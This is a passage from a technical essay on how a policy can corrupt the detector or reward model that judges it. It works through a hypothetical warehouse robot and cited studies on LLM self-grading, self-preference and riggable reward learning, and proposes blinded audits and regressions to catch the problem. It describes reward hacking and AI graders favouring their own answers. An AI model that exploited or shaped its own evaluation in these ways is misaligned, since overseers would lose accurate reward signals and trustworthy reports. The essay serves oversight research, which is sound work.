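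One useful check compared the error estimated from changes in score with the reward model's actual error. The two had the same sign in about 93% of cases, and in 99.6% of those where the actual error was larger than the median. This is good support for the method, but only when the labels are correct.

### When retraining helps instead

By contrast, the reward models of Wolf and colleagues became harder to exploit with retraining, probably because the two set-ups differ.

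Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round, whereas the neural-network simulation added five cases. They trained every reward model from the same starting point, while Gauthier and colleagues kept adjusting one detector. Wolf and colleagues also compared training on only the latest round, on a constant-size sample from all rounds, and on all the accumulated data. Using all the data gave by far the best results.

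That agrees with the simulation in which keeping the full history nearly eliminated the collapse. Both results suggest that filling the training set with cases from the policy is much less dangerous if older cases stay in it, but each retraining then takes longer than the last.

The policy that each round starts from also matters. Wolf and colleagues got robust results by returning to the original policy each time, though this limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation. If a warehouse never resets its robot, the robot will therefore keep acting on habits it learned from version 1 of the detector, and that behaviour will go into version 2's training data.

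Neither experiment included labelers who consistently misjudge something. With such labelers, the robot's share of the training set could do more damage. Suppose a tenth of crushed corners are split along the bottom edge, which the camera barely sees, and staff nearly always pass them. A thousand parcels moved by people include 10 crushed corners, which add about one false label to the training set. A thousand moved by the robot include 200 crushed corners and add about 20 false labels, even though the staff are equally careful in both cases. One such label will probably have little effect on the detector, but 20 similar ones may be enough to teach it to accept this kind of split.

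These two problems affect different parcels. Repeated false labels produce favourable flips on the parcels the robot handles now, which raises its gain. Forgetting produces favourable flips on parcels the robot has stopped making, while correct labels on its current parcels produce mostly unfavourable flips. The current robot's gain may then look reassuringly low despite the forgetting.

Developers can check for forgetting by running both versions on older photographs, including some from early in the robot's training. If the lost flags are concentrated on kinds of damage that were common in the old training set but are missing from the new one, developers can put the old photographs back and retrain. Flips caused by forgetting should then mostly disappear.

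### Labels that repeat the policy's mistakes

The labels often come partly from the detector or the policy, not entirely from someone outside the loop as assumed so far. When they do, an error by either one can be used as evidence that the error was correct.

The FDA guidance also advises manufacturers not to judge a new test against a combined procedure that uses the new test's own result, since such a standard will probably favour the new test. A mild version of this problem appears in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of a laboratory test for respiratory viruses. For four viruses, the researchers took the samples on which RespiV and an established test disagreed, ran a third test on them, and used the majority result to judge both original tests. RespiV's own result was therefore one of the three used to judge it. The researchers didn't run the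 third test where the first two agreed, because those two already formed a majority. They did not infer the clinical truth from agreement between the tests, but their consensus could still favour RespiV.

The same thing can happen by default in the warehouse. Of the 200 crushed corners in the robot's thousand parcels, version 1 flagged 60 and passed 140. Suppose reviewers examine the 60 and correctly confirm that all are damaged, while the developers label every unflagged parcel "undamaged" because nobody complained about it. The training set now contains 60 crushed corners labelled "damaged" and 140 labelled "undamaged".

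If version 2 can't tell the two groups apart, it will learn that a crushed corner has a 30% chance of being damage, and with a threshold of 50% it will pass all 200. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it will reproduce version 1's verdicts. A real detector would fall in between, like the version 2 that kept only 20 of the 60 flags. So that result could have occurred even with perfect reviewers, if the developers treated the absence of a flag as a "no damage" label.

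Language-model developers sometimes let a model grade its own answers. A model that makes a mistake when answering will often make the same mistake when grading, so its grading errors tend to favour it. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right, then wrongly reject 7 of its right answers and accept 24 of its 30 wrong ones, making 31 grading errors. An outside grader with a random 31% error rate would make the same number of errors on average, but would accept only about 9 wrong answers and reject about 22 right ones. Although the two graders are equally accurate on average, the self-grader would score the model 17 points too high and the outside grader would score it about 12 points too low.

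Freezing the grader prevents the policy from corrupting it during training, but doesn't remove errors the two already share. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the frozen grader was a copy of the model from which the policy started, and it scored an answer by how predictable the words were under that model. Any falsehood that was predictable under the original model could therefore get a high "true" score. Using a different model for the final comparison was a sensible precaution.

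Human labelers are outside the loop only as long as the policy doesn't affect their judgment. Optimizing a system for people's approval can cause evaluators to make more mistakes, because a bad result that looks good to them gets the same reward as a good one.

Labels that repeat old errors can be hard to notice because they may cause very few flips. Version 2 then agrees with version 1 and the robot's reward stays about the same, although correct labels should usually have reduced it. The shuffled retrainings won't show the problem if they use the same default labels, because every repeat will lack the same corrections.

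The developers need labels from people who have seen neither the detector's verdicts nor the robot's record, both for parcels that produced flips and for parcels that didn't. In the example with default labels, about 14 of 20 randomly sampled crushed corners would be wrongly labelled undamaged in the training set.

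## Telling a genuine overbreadth fix from an error that favours the policy

The developers can use labels from people who haven't seen the detector's outputs to check whether a change in the robot's favour is a fix or an error. First, the developers need to know which fixes should raise the reward. That depends on whether the goal rewards or penalises the concept, and on whether the old detector applied it too broadly or too narrowly.

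| | Old detector too broad | Old detector too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Goal penalises the concept ("damaged") | A correct repair removes undeserved penalties, so the reward rises | A correct repair adds missing penalties, so the reward falls |
| Goal rewards the concept ("upright") | A correct repair removes undeserved points, so the reward falls | A correct repair adds missing points, so the reward rises |

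Narrowing an overbroad detector therefore raises the reward only if the goal penalises the concept. The reward model that Luo and colleagues studied gave too much credit for opening the wrong drawer, so it applied a rewarded concept too broadly. A correct repair would have lowered the robot's reward. If a developer announced such a repair and the robot's reward went up, the update must have changed something else as well.

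The parcel robot is a harder case. "Damaged" is a penalised concept and version 1 of the detector was too broad, so a correct repair removes flags, just as laundering does.

### Two warehouses with the same records

The developers have both versions of the detector, the robot's policy and a list of every parcel on which the versions disagree. They might hope that some clever calculation on these records could separate repairs from errors, but none can:

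1. Each version's verdict depends only on the camera image and the version's parameters.
2. The robot's movements depend only on the camera images and the policy's parameters.
3. Two warehouses can therefore have the same images, movements, verdicts and rewards even if different parcels are damaged, as long as the camera can't see the difference.
4. A calculation that uses only these records gives the same answer in both warehouses.
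5. If the flips are repairs in one warehouse and errors in the other, that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

Suppose version 2 removes the flags from 200 parcels with bent corners in each of two warehouses. In the first, the cardboard is bent but whole, which the house rule allows. In the second, all 200 parcels have also split along the bottom edge, where the camera can't see. The robot's gain is the same in both warehouses, as is the covariance of that gain with the robot's habits. The correction logs also match, because staff working from the photographs would have entered the same labels.

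Step 3 is the easiest to dispute, since most damage leaves a visible mark. But a second pair of warehouses can have the same parcels and images and differ only in whether they count a corner crushed flat as "damaged". Someone who calls the corner damaged after looking at a photograph is using knowledge of the rule, and the two detectors differ on that rule.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each input. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves something similar for a single unreliable annotator. If an inspector calls 30% of crushed corners damaged, the inspector may always be right, or 60% may be damaged and the inspector misses half of them.

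One apparent way out is to compare several detectors. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives a method that works if the classifiers make independent errors. A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three detectors each err equally often on damaged and sound parcels. Let cᵢ be twice detector i's accuracy minus 1, and let rᵢⱼ be twice the rate at which detectors i and j agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, rᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ, so

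c₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

If each pair agrees on 82% of parcels, every r is 0.64, every c is 0.8, and every detector is 90% accurate. (They could also all be 10% accurate, so the method has to assume that they beat chance.)

Successive versions of one detector don't make independent errors. Suppose versions 1 and 2 are each 90% accurate but share most of their mistakes, so they agree on 94% of parcels. An independent third detector, also 90% accurate, agrees with each of them on 82%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 97% for the two versions and 84% for the third detector. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) notes that, in general, the accuracies are not identifiable when classifiers share errors in this way.

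Buying the other detectors from different companies may not help much. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-reading models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. On 134 of 1,500 questions, every readable answer was the same and contradicted the official label. The researchers call these "candidates" for label errors and leave the decision to human reviewers.

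So the developers need outside information about what "damaged" means and which parcels are damaged. The best source is a set of adjudicated labels, which are verdicts by judges who follow a definition fixed in advance and don't know which policy or detector version is involved.

### Two audits of the same update

Suppose the developers run both versions on 5,000 of the robot's parcels, and version 2 produces 200 favourable flips and 60 unfavourable ones. The table shows two results the judges might return.

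| Invented example | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable flips that are wrong | 30 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Unfavourable flips that are wrong | 10 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Damaged parcels that version 1 flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Share of these that wrongly lost the flag | 10% | 1% |
| Sound parcels that version 1 didn't flag | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of these that wrongly gained a flag | 0.25% | 1% |

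The usual summary figures are nearly the same for the two audits. The robot gains 140 flags' worth of reward in both. Version 2 makes 40 new mistakes in A and 43 in B. If version 1's other 700 verdicts were mistakes, accuracy rises from 86.0% to 89.6% in A and 89.5% in B.

Dividing the wrong flips by all flips in the same direction is worse, because it can indicate bias in the wrong direction. In A, 15% of the favourable flips and 17% of the unfavourable ones are wrong, which looks balanced. In B, the shares are 1.5% and 67%, which makes the update look biased against the robot.

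These shares are misleading because they also depend on how many correct repairs the update made. Each kind of mistake should instead be measured as a fraction of the parcels on which it was possible. Version 2 can wrongly remove a flag only from the 300 damaged parcels that version 1 flagged, and can wrongly add one only to the 4,000 sound parcels that version 1 passed. In B both error rates are 1%, as we would expect if mistakes were spread evenly. In A a damaged parcel was 40 times as likely to lose its flag wrongly as a sound one was to gain a flag wrongly. If mistakes had been equally likely on all 4,300 parcels, only about 3 of A's 40 mistakes would have favoured the robot.

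Only A therefore suggests laundering but doesn't prove it, because the chance of a random error may depend on whether a parcel is damaged. Damage comes in many forms, some of them faint, while most undamaged parcels look alike. A detector could easily be much less reliable on damaged parcels without favouring anyone.

### Matched parcels from other policies

The developers can test this explanation on damaged parcels that the trained robot didn't handle. They collect parcels handled by people and by the untrained robot, keep the damaged ones that version 1 flagged, and match them to the trained robot's 300 by difficulty, for example by the share of judges who saw damage and the approximate repair cost.

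If 27 of 300 matched parcels also wrongly lose their flags, the rate is 9%, against 10% for the robot's parcels, so difficulty explains nearly all of the robot's rate. If only 6 of the 300 do, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 12. Version 2's mistakes would then be concentrated on the kind of damage the robot causes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a comparison like this on language models that judge answers. Earlier researchers had found that these judges often vote for their own answer even when it is the worse one, and called this self-preference. But a judge that got a question wrong may just be bad at judging that question. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the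 judge voted for the replacement.

Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. An unmatched error rate therefore doesn't show whether the errors are almost entirely due to difficulty or reflect a substantial bias.

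The matching in that experiment was imperfect because two answers can be wrong for different reasons. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only answers with the same mistake and got consistent results, though with more uncertainty.

With parcels, such close matching would hide an error that favours the policy. The detector's only input is the image, so it will treat a flat-crushed corner the same way whether a robot or a person crushed it. If the developers match crushed corners only with other crushed corners, the error rates will be about equal even if every wrong label was on a crushed corner. They should match on how hard the damage is to recognise and let the type of damage vary.

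Another useful comparison is a robot trained against an unrelated detector. It would probably handle parcels as roughly as the first robot, but it would have learned to exploit different faults.

### Parcels that didn't flip

The figures of 300 and 4,000 come from judging parcels that mostly didn't flip. Judges who see only the flips can count the mistakes but not the parcels where a mistake could have occurred.

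The developers could have 660 of the 5,000 parcels judged instead of all of them. In audit A, 500 parcels keep their flags under version 2 and 4,240 remain unflagged. The judges could examine all 260 flips and a random 200 from each of these two groups. About 54% of the sampled flagged parcels would turn out to be damaged, which implies around 270 of the 500. Adding the 30 damaged parcels that lost their flags gives 300. Sampling error in this total would move the 10% error rate only to between 9% and 11%.

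The sample also reveals mistakes that both versions make, which re-checking only the disagreements would miss, as in the chlamydia example. These can be most of the mistakes. In an example from the FDA's 2003 draft guidance, a new test makes eight mistakes, seven of them among the 211 patients (out of 220) on whom it agrees with an older test. The FDA also pointed out that researchers who settle only the disagreements and revise their results accordingly will see the apparent agreement improve, even if they settle them by tossing a coin.

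In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a group of language models to find possible label errors in four datasets. Two of the researchers re-judged every example on which the models contradicted the original label, and the team kept the other labels without checking them. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, which is probably too low, since nobody looked for errors that the models shared. Every correction also raised the models' score as a group, because it replaced a label they had disputed with the one they had chosen.

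### Keeping the judges blind

Nahum and colleagues took useful precautions against bias. They shuffled the examples, hid both the original labels and the models' labels, and had each expert judge the examples alone first. The experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples before discussing their differences and 93.2% afterward. The initial agreement rate better reflects how ambiguous the cases are, so the developers should record this rate for their own judges before the judges confer.

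In a warehouse, the judges should see parcels from the robot and from the comparison policies in one random order, with flipped and unflipped parcels mixed together. Besides hiding the labels, the developers should remove dates, station numbers and any view of the gripper. Staff who entered the corrections shouldn't be judges.

The judges may still recognise the robot's parcels by the damage itself if the robot causes nearly all the crushed corners. The developers can make this clue less reliable by adding parcels whose corners were crushed in other ways, including some they crushed on purpose. They can also ask the judges to guess which policy handled each parcel. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

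Where possible, the judges should handle the parcels instead of looking at photographs. Judges who see only the detector's images can't detect a split along the bottom edge any better than the detector can.

### Judges who make mistakes

Even unbiased judges can make a harmless update look suspicious. Suppose the judges in audit B are right 95% of the time on damaged and sound parcels alike. Of the 200 favourable flips, 197 are correct, but the judges will mark about 10 of these as wrong. They will also recognise nearly all of the 3 real errors, so they will report about 13 wrong flips instead of 3. When they judge the other parcels with the same accuracy, the rates of 1% and 1% become 4.2% and 1.0%, which makes B look like a mild case of laundering.

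A standard formula corrects for this, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges:

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judges' sensitivity to damage and their specificity are both 0.95, and in audit B they label 6.35% of the favourable flips as damaged. The formula gives (0.0635 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9 = 0.015, which matches the true rate of 3 in 200.

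The developers have to estimate both rates, for example by having a sample of parcels taken apart. Using one set of estimates for every policy can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The formula's denominator measures the judge's quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one automated judge scored 0.38 on answers by the language model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Differences like this can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, applying the same correction to two models produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

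The warehouse's judges may likewise be good at spotting the torn boxes people produce but poor at spotting the split corners the robot produces. So the developers need separate estimates for each policy's parcels, and preferably for each main type of damage.

No correction helps if the judges never report the error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations. Without independent human data, that result put no limit on the true failure rate. In audit A, judges who accept crushed corners as readily as the staff did would find few of the 30 errors, and A would look like an ordinary repair. Asking the same staff to recheck their own labels would be no better, for the reason the FDA's draft gives about re-running either of two disputed tests.

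### Two supporting signs

If laundering is occurring, the gain should grow from one saved checkpoint of the robot to the next, but a correct repair can produce the same pattern. Suppose the faster grips also scuff more tape, so that scuffed parcels rise from 10% to 20% to 30% of the robot's output over three checkpoints. If version 2 correctly removes the flags from three-quarters of these parcels, the gain grows from 0.075 to 0.150 to 0.225 flags per parcel.

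The same ambiguity arises in research on self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger language models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because their answers are better.

The rate of wrong favourable flips is therefore a better measure to track than the gain. But this rate could rise even if retraining doesn't favour the policy. A well-trained robot has learned to avoid the obvious flags, so the damaged parcels that are still flagged may be borderline, and an ordinary retraining would flip more of these by chance. If that explains the rise, retrainings that change only the random seed would show the same rise.

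To check for the other sign, the developers retrain version 2 with the labels of parcels that the robot handled replaced by labels of other parcels, and repeat this with several seeds. If the wrong favourable flips vanish, the robot's parcels were probably their source.

But a genuine repair may vanish as well, because the new detector won't learn to accept scuffed tape if most of the examples in the training set were on the robot's parcels. The wrong flips may also disappear simply because the detector was trained on fewer crushed corners. A better experiment keeps the robot's photographs but replaces their labels with adjudicated ones. If the tape repair survives and the wrong flips disappear, the labels caused those flips, not the choice of photographs.

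Developers have to measure the baseline again each time they leave something out. For example, Degtiarev and colleagues' audit measured the share of questions that models answered equally well with and without the picture. The share was 20.2% with all three models, but it rose to between 25.5% and 34.4% when they left one out. Most of this increase was chance, because fewer models produce more ties. The excess over a shuffled baseline rose much less, from 3.2 points to between 3.6 and 7.7.

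### A correct fix bundled with wrong relabelings

Of the 200 favourable flips in Audit A, 170 are repairs and 30 are errors. Rejecting version 2 would bring back the unfair penalties, but accepting it would reward the robot for real damage.

Sorting the flips by type of parcel may separate genuine fixes from errors. Suppose 160 of the favourable flips concern scuffed tape, with one wrong, and 40 concern crushed corners, with 29 wrong. The developers can then keep the tape corrections, replace the corner labels with adjudicated ones, and retrain the detector. They should check the retrained detector on both types, because changing the labels for one can affect its verdicts on the other.

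If they try enough ways of sorting the flips, some type of parcel will look bad by chance. They can guard against this by using half of the judged flips to choose the types and the other half to calculate the error rates.

Some wrong favourable flips occur because a correct repair exposes an old fault, not because labels are wrong. Suppose a parcel has scuffed tape and a corner crushed flat. Version 1 couldn't recognise the crushed corner but flagged the parcel because of the tape, so its verdict was right for the wrong reason. Once a correct repair trains version 2 to ignore scuffed tape, the parcel passes and the robot gains. The audit will correctly count this as a wrong favourable flip, but it isn't laundering. Retraining on adjudicated tape labels would leave the flip in place, so the detector has to be trained to recognise crushed corners.

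### When the definition moves

The audits so far rely on "damaged" having a fixed meaning. Experiments suggest that people can change what they count as an instance of a concept without meaning to.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200, the students began to call purplish dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for it. Similar shifts occurred with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, participants' concept of blue narrowed.

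That last result is the most worrying for the warehouse. A robot that crushes many corners fills the labeling queue with damage, so mildly crushed corners may start to look acceptable to the labelers, which would shift their standard in the robot's favour. If the robot made damage rarer, the same effect would make their standard stricter.

Later studies make the direction harder to predict. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells, and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without this feedback, there was no significant change in either direction. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study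 of skin lesions, found the same pattern, and the reluctance carried over into the next set of images. Rare damage could therefore make a warehouse's labelers stricter or more lenient, depending partly on whether anyone tells them about their mistakes, so the developers have to measure the shift.

People also revise their standards deliberately as they see more cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model that extracted names from tweets. Two of them required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most items. The researchers called such changes criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed it again and suggested that people might be reacting to the particular outputs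 in front of them instead of discovering what they had wanted all along.

One of Shankar and colleagues' participants said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The parcel detector's written rule about damage, for example, may well not mention corners crushed flat, and somebody would then have to extend it. If the people extending it have mostly seen the robot's parcels, they may base the extension on whatever the robot usually does.

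Having people rate an unchanged control item in each round can reveal a shift in their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, along with one human-written idea that stayed the same. Between the rounds, the AI system was tuned to the first ratings. Its ideas then scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged idea gained 0.44 points, and subtracting that gain left no improvement.

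The result is uncertain because the 0.44 could have been due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01). Each person rated only one control idea, and a single person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. A warehouse would do better to keep about a hundred parcels with borderline damage and mix them into every round of labeling.

Suppose the staff called 80 of 100 stored parcels damaged last year and call only 65 of them damaged now. The parcels are the same, so the staff's standard must have loosened. Zhang and colleagues subtracted such a shift to find out whether the ideas had improved. The developers shouldn't subtract it here, because laundering can happen when the robot makes crushed corners common and the standard loosens as a result. They should have the judges work from the original definition, and keep the mix of damaged and sound parcels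 the same in every round so that the judges' standard is less likely to shift too.

If the warehouse openly decides to change the definition, the judges can assess each flip under both the old rule and the new one. If 25 of audit A's 30 wrong favourable flips are right under a new rule that allows flat-crushed corners, the other 5 are errors under both rules. The audit can't settle whether to accept the 25, because that depends on what the warehouse wants. The managers can at least write the new rule using parcels from comparison policies, before they learn how it would affect the robot's reward. The developers should then record the 25 flips as a change of goal, not a repair, because version 1 had judged those parcels correctly under the old rule.

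## Testing a series of versions, and testing by experiment

One update's errors can favour the robot by luck, so developers need to examine many retrainings to show that a detector's changes *consistently* favour the policy. They can look back over a series of released versions, or repeat a retraining many times as an experiment. Either way, they need to know how a retraining would turn out if the policy had no influence on it.

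### Learning that a policy can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the process only discovers those facts. They call it unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected final reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

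Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer determines which career the child's reward function will favour. Banking is easier, so the child gets 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
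|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" at random, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. When they answer independently, the child can't expect to do better by choosing which one to ask. But if they disagree, the child's career depends on which one the child asked rather than on any fact about the world.

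In the last row, the child determines the reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under either reward function.

One of their simulated agents avoided learning altogether. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but as long as the agent asked neither, its reward was an even mix of the rewards for doctor and banker. It went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own reward function, but −0.1 by the correct one.

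Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and relabeling photographs between versions is such a modification. The developers should therefore expect their detector to fall short of the ideal, and measure by how much and in which direction.

### Predicting the next change

Unriggability has a consequence that can be tested. Suppose the child currently expects a 50% chance of "banker". If asking the mother raised that chance to 60% on average, the child could shift the expected result by asking her, and the process would be riggable. In an unriggable process, therefore,

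average of the next expectation, after any action = current expectation

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Its next change can be large, but nobody can predict the direction on average.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whichever it chooses, white and black each have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win.

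A detector could likewise become stricter as often as it becomes more lenient, yet always become more lenient about whatever damage the robot is causing at the time. So the developers need to test whether the changes are related to the robot's habits, as well as whether they average to zero.

They can do this with a regression. For each kind of parcel k and each new version, they fit

s(k) = α + β × w(k) + γ × d(k) + error

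Here s(k) is the average change in reward for parcels of kind k, w(k) is the rate at which the optimized policy produces them divided by the comparison policy's rate, and d(k) is their average damage score from the old version. If the changes have nothing to do with the robot's habits, β should be close to its value in the shuffled retrainings. In the earlier example with three kinds of parcel, the slope from regressing s on w alone is their covariance divided by the variance of w, or 0.0195 / 1.03 ≈ 0.019 lost flags per parcel for each unit of w.

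The developers must measure w before the staff start relabeling. If they measure it after the robot has trained on the new version, the robot may have moved towards whatever that version happens to pass. The slope would then be positive even if the robot had no influence on the update.

They should also use the detector's estimated probability of damage here, not its verdict, because verdicts can change predictably even if the detector uses its evidence perfectly. Suppose a detector gives a corner a 40% chance of being damaged, and new evidence will change this to either 80% or 0% with equal probability. The average stays at 40%, as it should. But if the detector flags corners above 50%, this corner is unflagged now and has a 50% chance of being flagged next time.

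### Noise that looks like overreaction

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied a similar regression to language models in *Martingale Score*. A separate model rated how strongly each language model believed a claim before and after reasoning about it, and the researchers regressed the change on the initial belief. For an ideal reasoner, the slope is zero. The slopes were often positive, meaning the models tended to move further towards what they already believed.

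This regression has a flaw when the beliefs are measured with noise, as Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. A belief that is measured too high by chance will probably be lower the next time, so even an ideal reasoner seems to overreact. If the true beliefs have variance V and the noise has variance σ², the slope for an ideal reasoner is

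−σ² / (V + σ²)

Akke and colleagues simulated an ideal reasoner with noisy measurements and got a slope of −0.035. They corrected for the noise by using the belief from one step earlier, which has its own independent noise:

corrected slope = Cov(change, earlier belief) / Cov(current belief, earlier belief)

This gave 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. The noise lowers the slope, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

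For a detector, much of the noise comes from the random seed. If damage scores have a true variance of 0.04 across parcels and the seed adds 0.01, regressing the change in score on the old score gives a slope of −0.2 even when nothing real has changed, because high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise. A trained robot's parcels mostly have low damage scores, so this effect tends to raise them, which works against the robot. A regression that doesn't allow for this could hide laundering.

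The developers can apply the same correction with the scores from two versions back. This correction fails if they train each version by continuing from the previous one, because the versions then share some of their noise. In that case, they could retrain the old version from scratch with two different seeds and use one copy to correct the other.

### News and noise in economic data

Economists have used this kind of test on official statistics for decades. Governments publish an early estimate of economic growth and revise it as more data arrive. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) contrast two explanations for the revisions. Under the "news" explanation, the early estimate was the best possible forecast, and the revision reflects information that became available later. Under the "noise" explanation, the early estimate was the true figure plus a measurement error, and the revision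 removes the error.

| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Can the early estimate predict the revision? | No | Yes |
| Is the revision correlated with the revised figure? | Yes | No |
| How much do the revised figures vary, compared with the early estimates? | More | Less |

Mankiw and Shapiro studied estimates of US gross national product from 1976 to 1982, and the results mostly fitted the news explanation. The revisions to real growth were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the estimate published 15 days after the quarter and the final one, but the earlier estimates didn't predict them. Large revisions are therefore not suspicious in themselves, and neither are large changes to a detector.

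In *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000) extended the test to seven large economies, with data going back to 1965 for some of them. They regressed each revision on the early estimate. The early estimate explained only 2% of the variation in revisions in the United States, but 42% in Japan, 52% in the United Kingdom and 62% in Italy. The British slope was −0.52, so when an early estimate was 1 point higher than usual, the later revision was on average about half a point lower than usual.

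They also checked whether anyone could have used the pattern at the time. For each quarter, they fitted the regression to earlier data only and used it to correct the new estimate. This cut the mean squared error of the British estimates from 1.30 to 0.62, but made the American ones slightly worse. Detector developers can likewise fit the regression to the first few updates and use it to predict the next.

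Faust and colleagues also ran a check that is even closer to the detector problem. They tested whether the last growth estimate before an election was too optimistic, since a government benefits from good economic news at that time. They had enough elections to test this in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found an effect only in Japan. Japan's pre-election growth figures were later revised down by about 0.3 percentage points more than other quarters' figures, or over one point at an annual rate.

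The error would have helped the government, but Faust and colleagues didn't conclude that anyone had manipulated the figures. Businesses may postpone investment until they know who has won the election, and the statisticians' methods may not allow for this. The effect did seem strongest in investment. Japanese governments can also choose when to hold elections, and may call them when the economy is strong and early estimates tend to be too high.

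The evidence was also weak. The effect was significant at the 10% level in the main regression and at the 5% level in the one without seasonal effects. With four independent tests at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%. Japan also had 16 elections in the data, compared with 8 to 10 in the other countries, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect elsewhere.

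Faust and colleagues caution that statistical agencies keep changing their methods, so a pattern in past revisions may not continue. Similarly, a pattern in a detector's past changes may not continue if the developers switch to a different kind of model or rewrite the labeling instructions partway through.

### Five updates in a row

Many detectors won't have enough versions for a good regression. A simpler test is to count how many updates in a row favoured the policy. If each update is equally likely to go either way and the changes are independent, the chance that five out of five favour it is

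(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

An update is rarely as likely to favour the robot as to disfavour it, because the baseline isn't zero. If an ordinary retraining has a 30% chance of favouring the robot, the chance of five in a row doing so is 0.2%. If the detector is overbroad and genuine repairs give each update an 80% chance of favouring the robot, the chance of five in a row is 33%. The developers can correct for this by counting an update as favourable only if its gain is above the median of the shuffled retrainings.

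It is harder to make the updates independent, because successive versions share most of their training data and often their staff. If each update has an 80% chance of going the same way as the last one, the chance that all five updates are favourable is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%.

Chance differences between versions have the opposite effect. Suppose the developers measure every version on the same parcels, and the versions' leniency varies independently around a fixed level. If one version is lenient by chance, the change to it is probably favourable and the change from it probably unfavourable. Five favourable changes in a row require six versions in ascending order of leniency, which has a chance of 1 in 720. So the true chance can be far above or far below 1 in 32.

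A run of favourable updates is weaker evidence if the developers searched the series for one. If each of 20 independent updates is equally likely to favour the policy or not, the chance of at least five favourable ones in a row somewhere in the series is about 25%.

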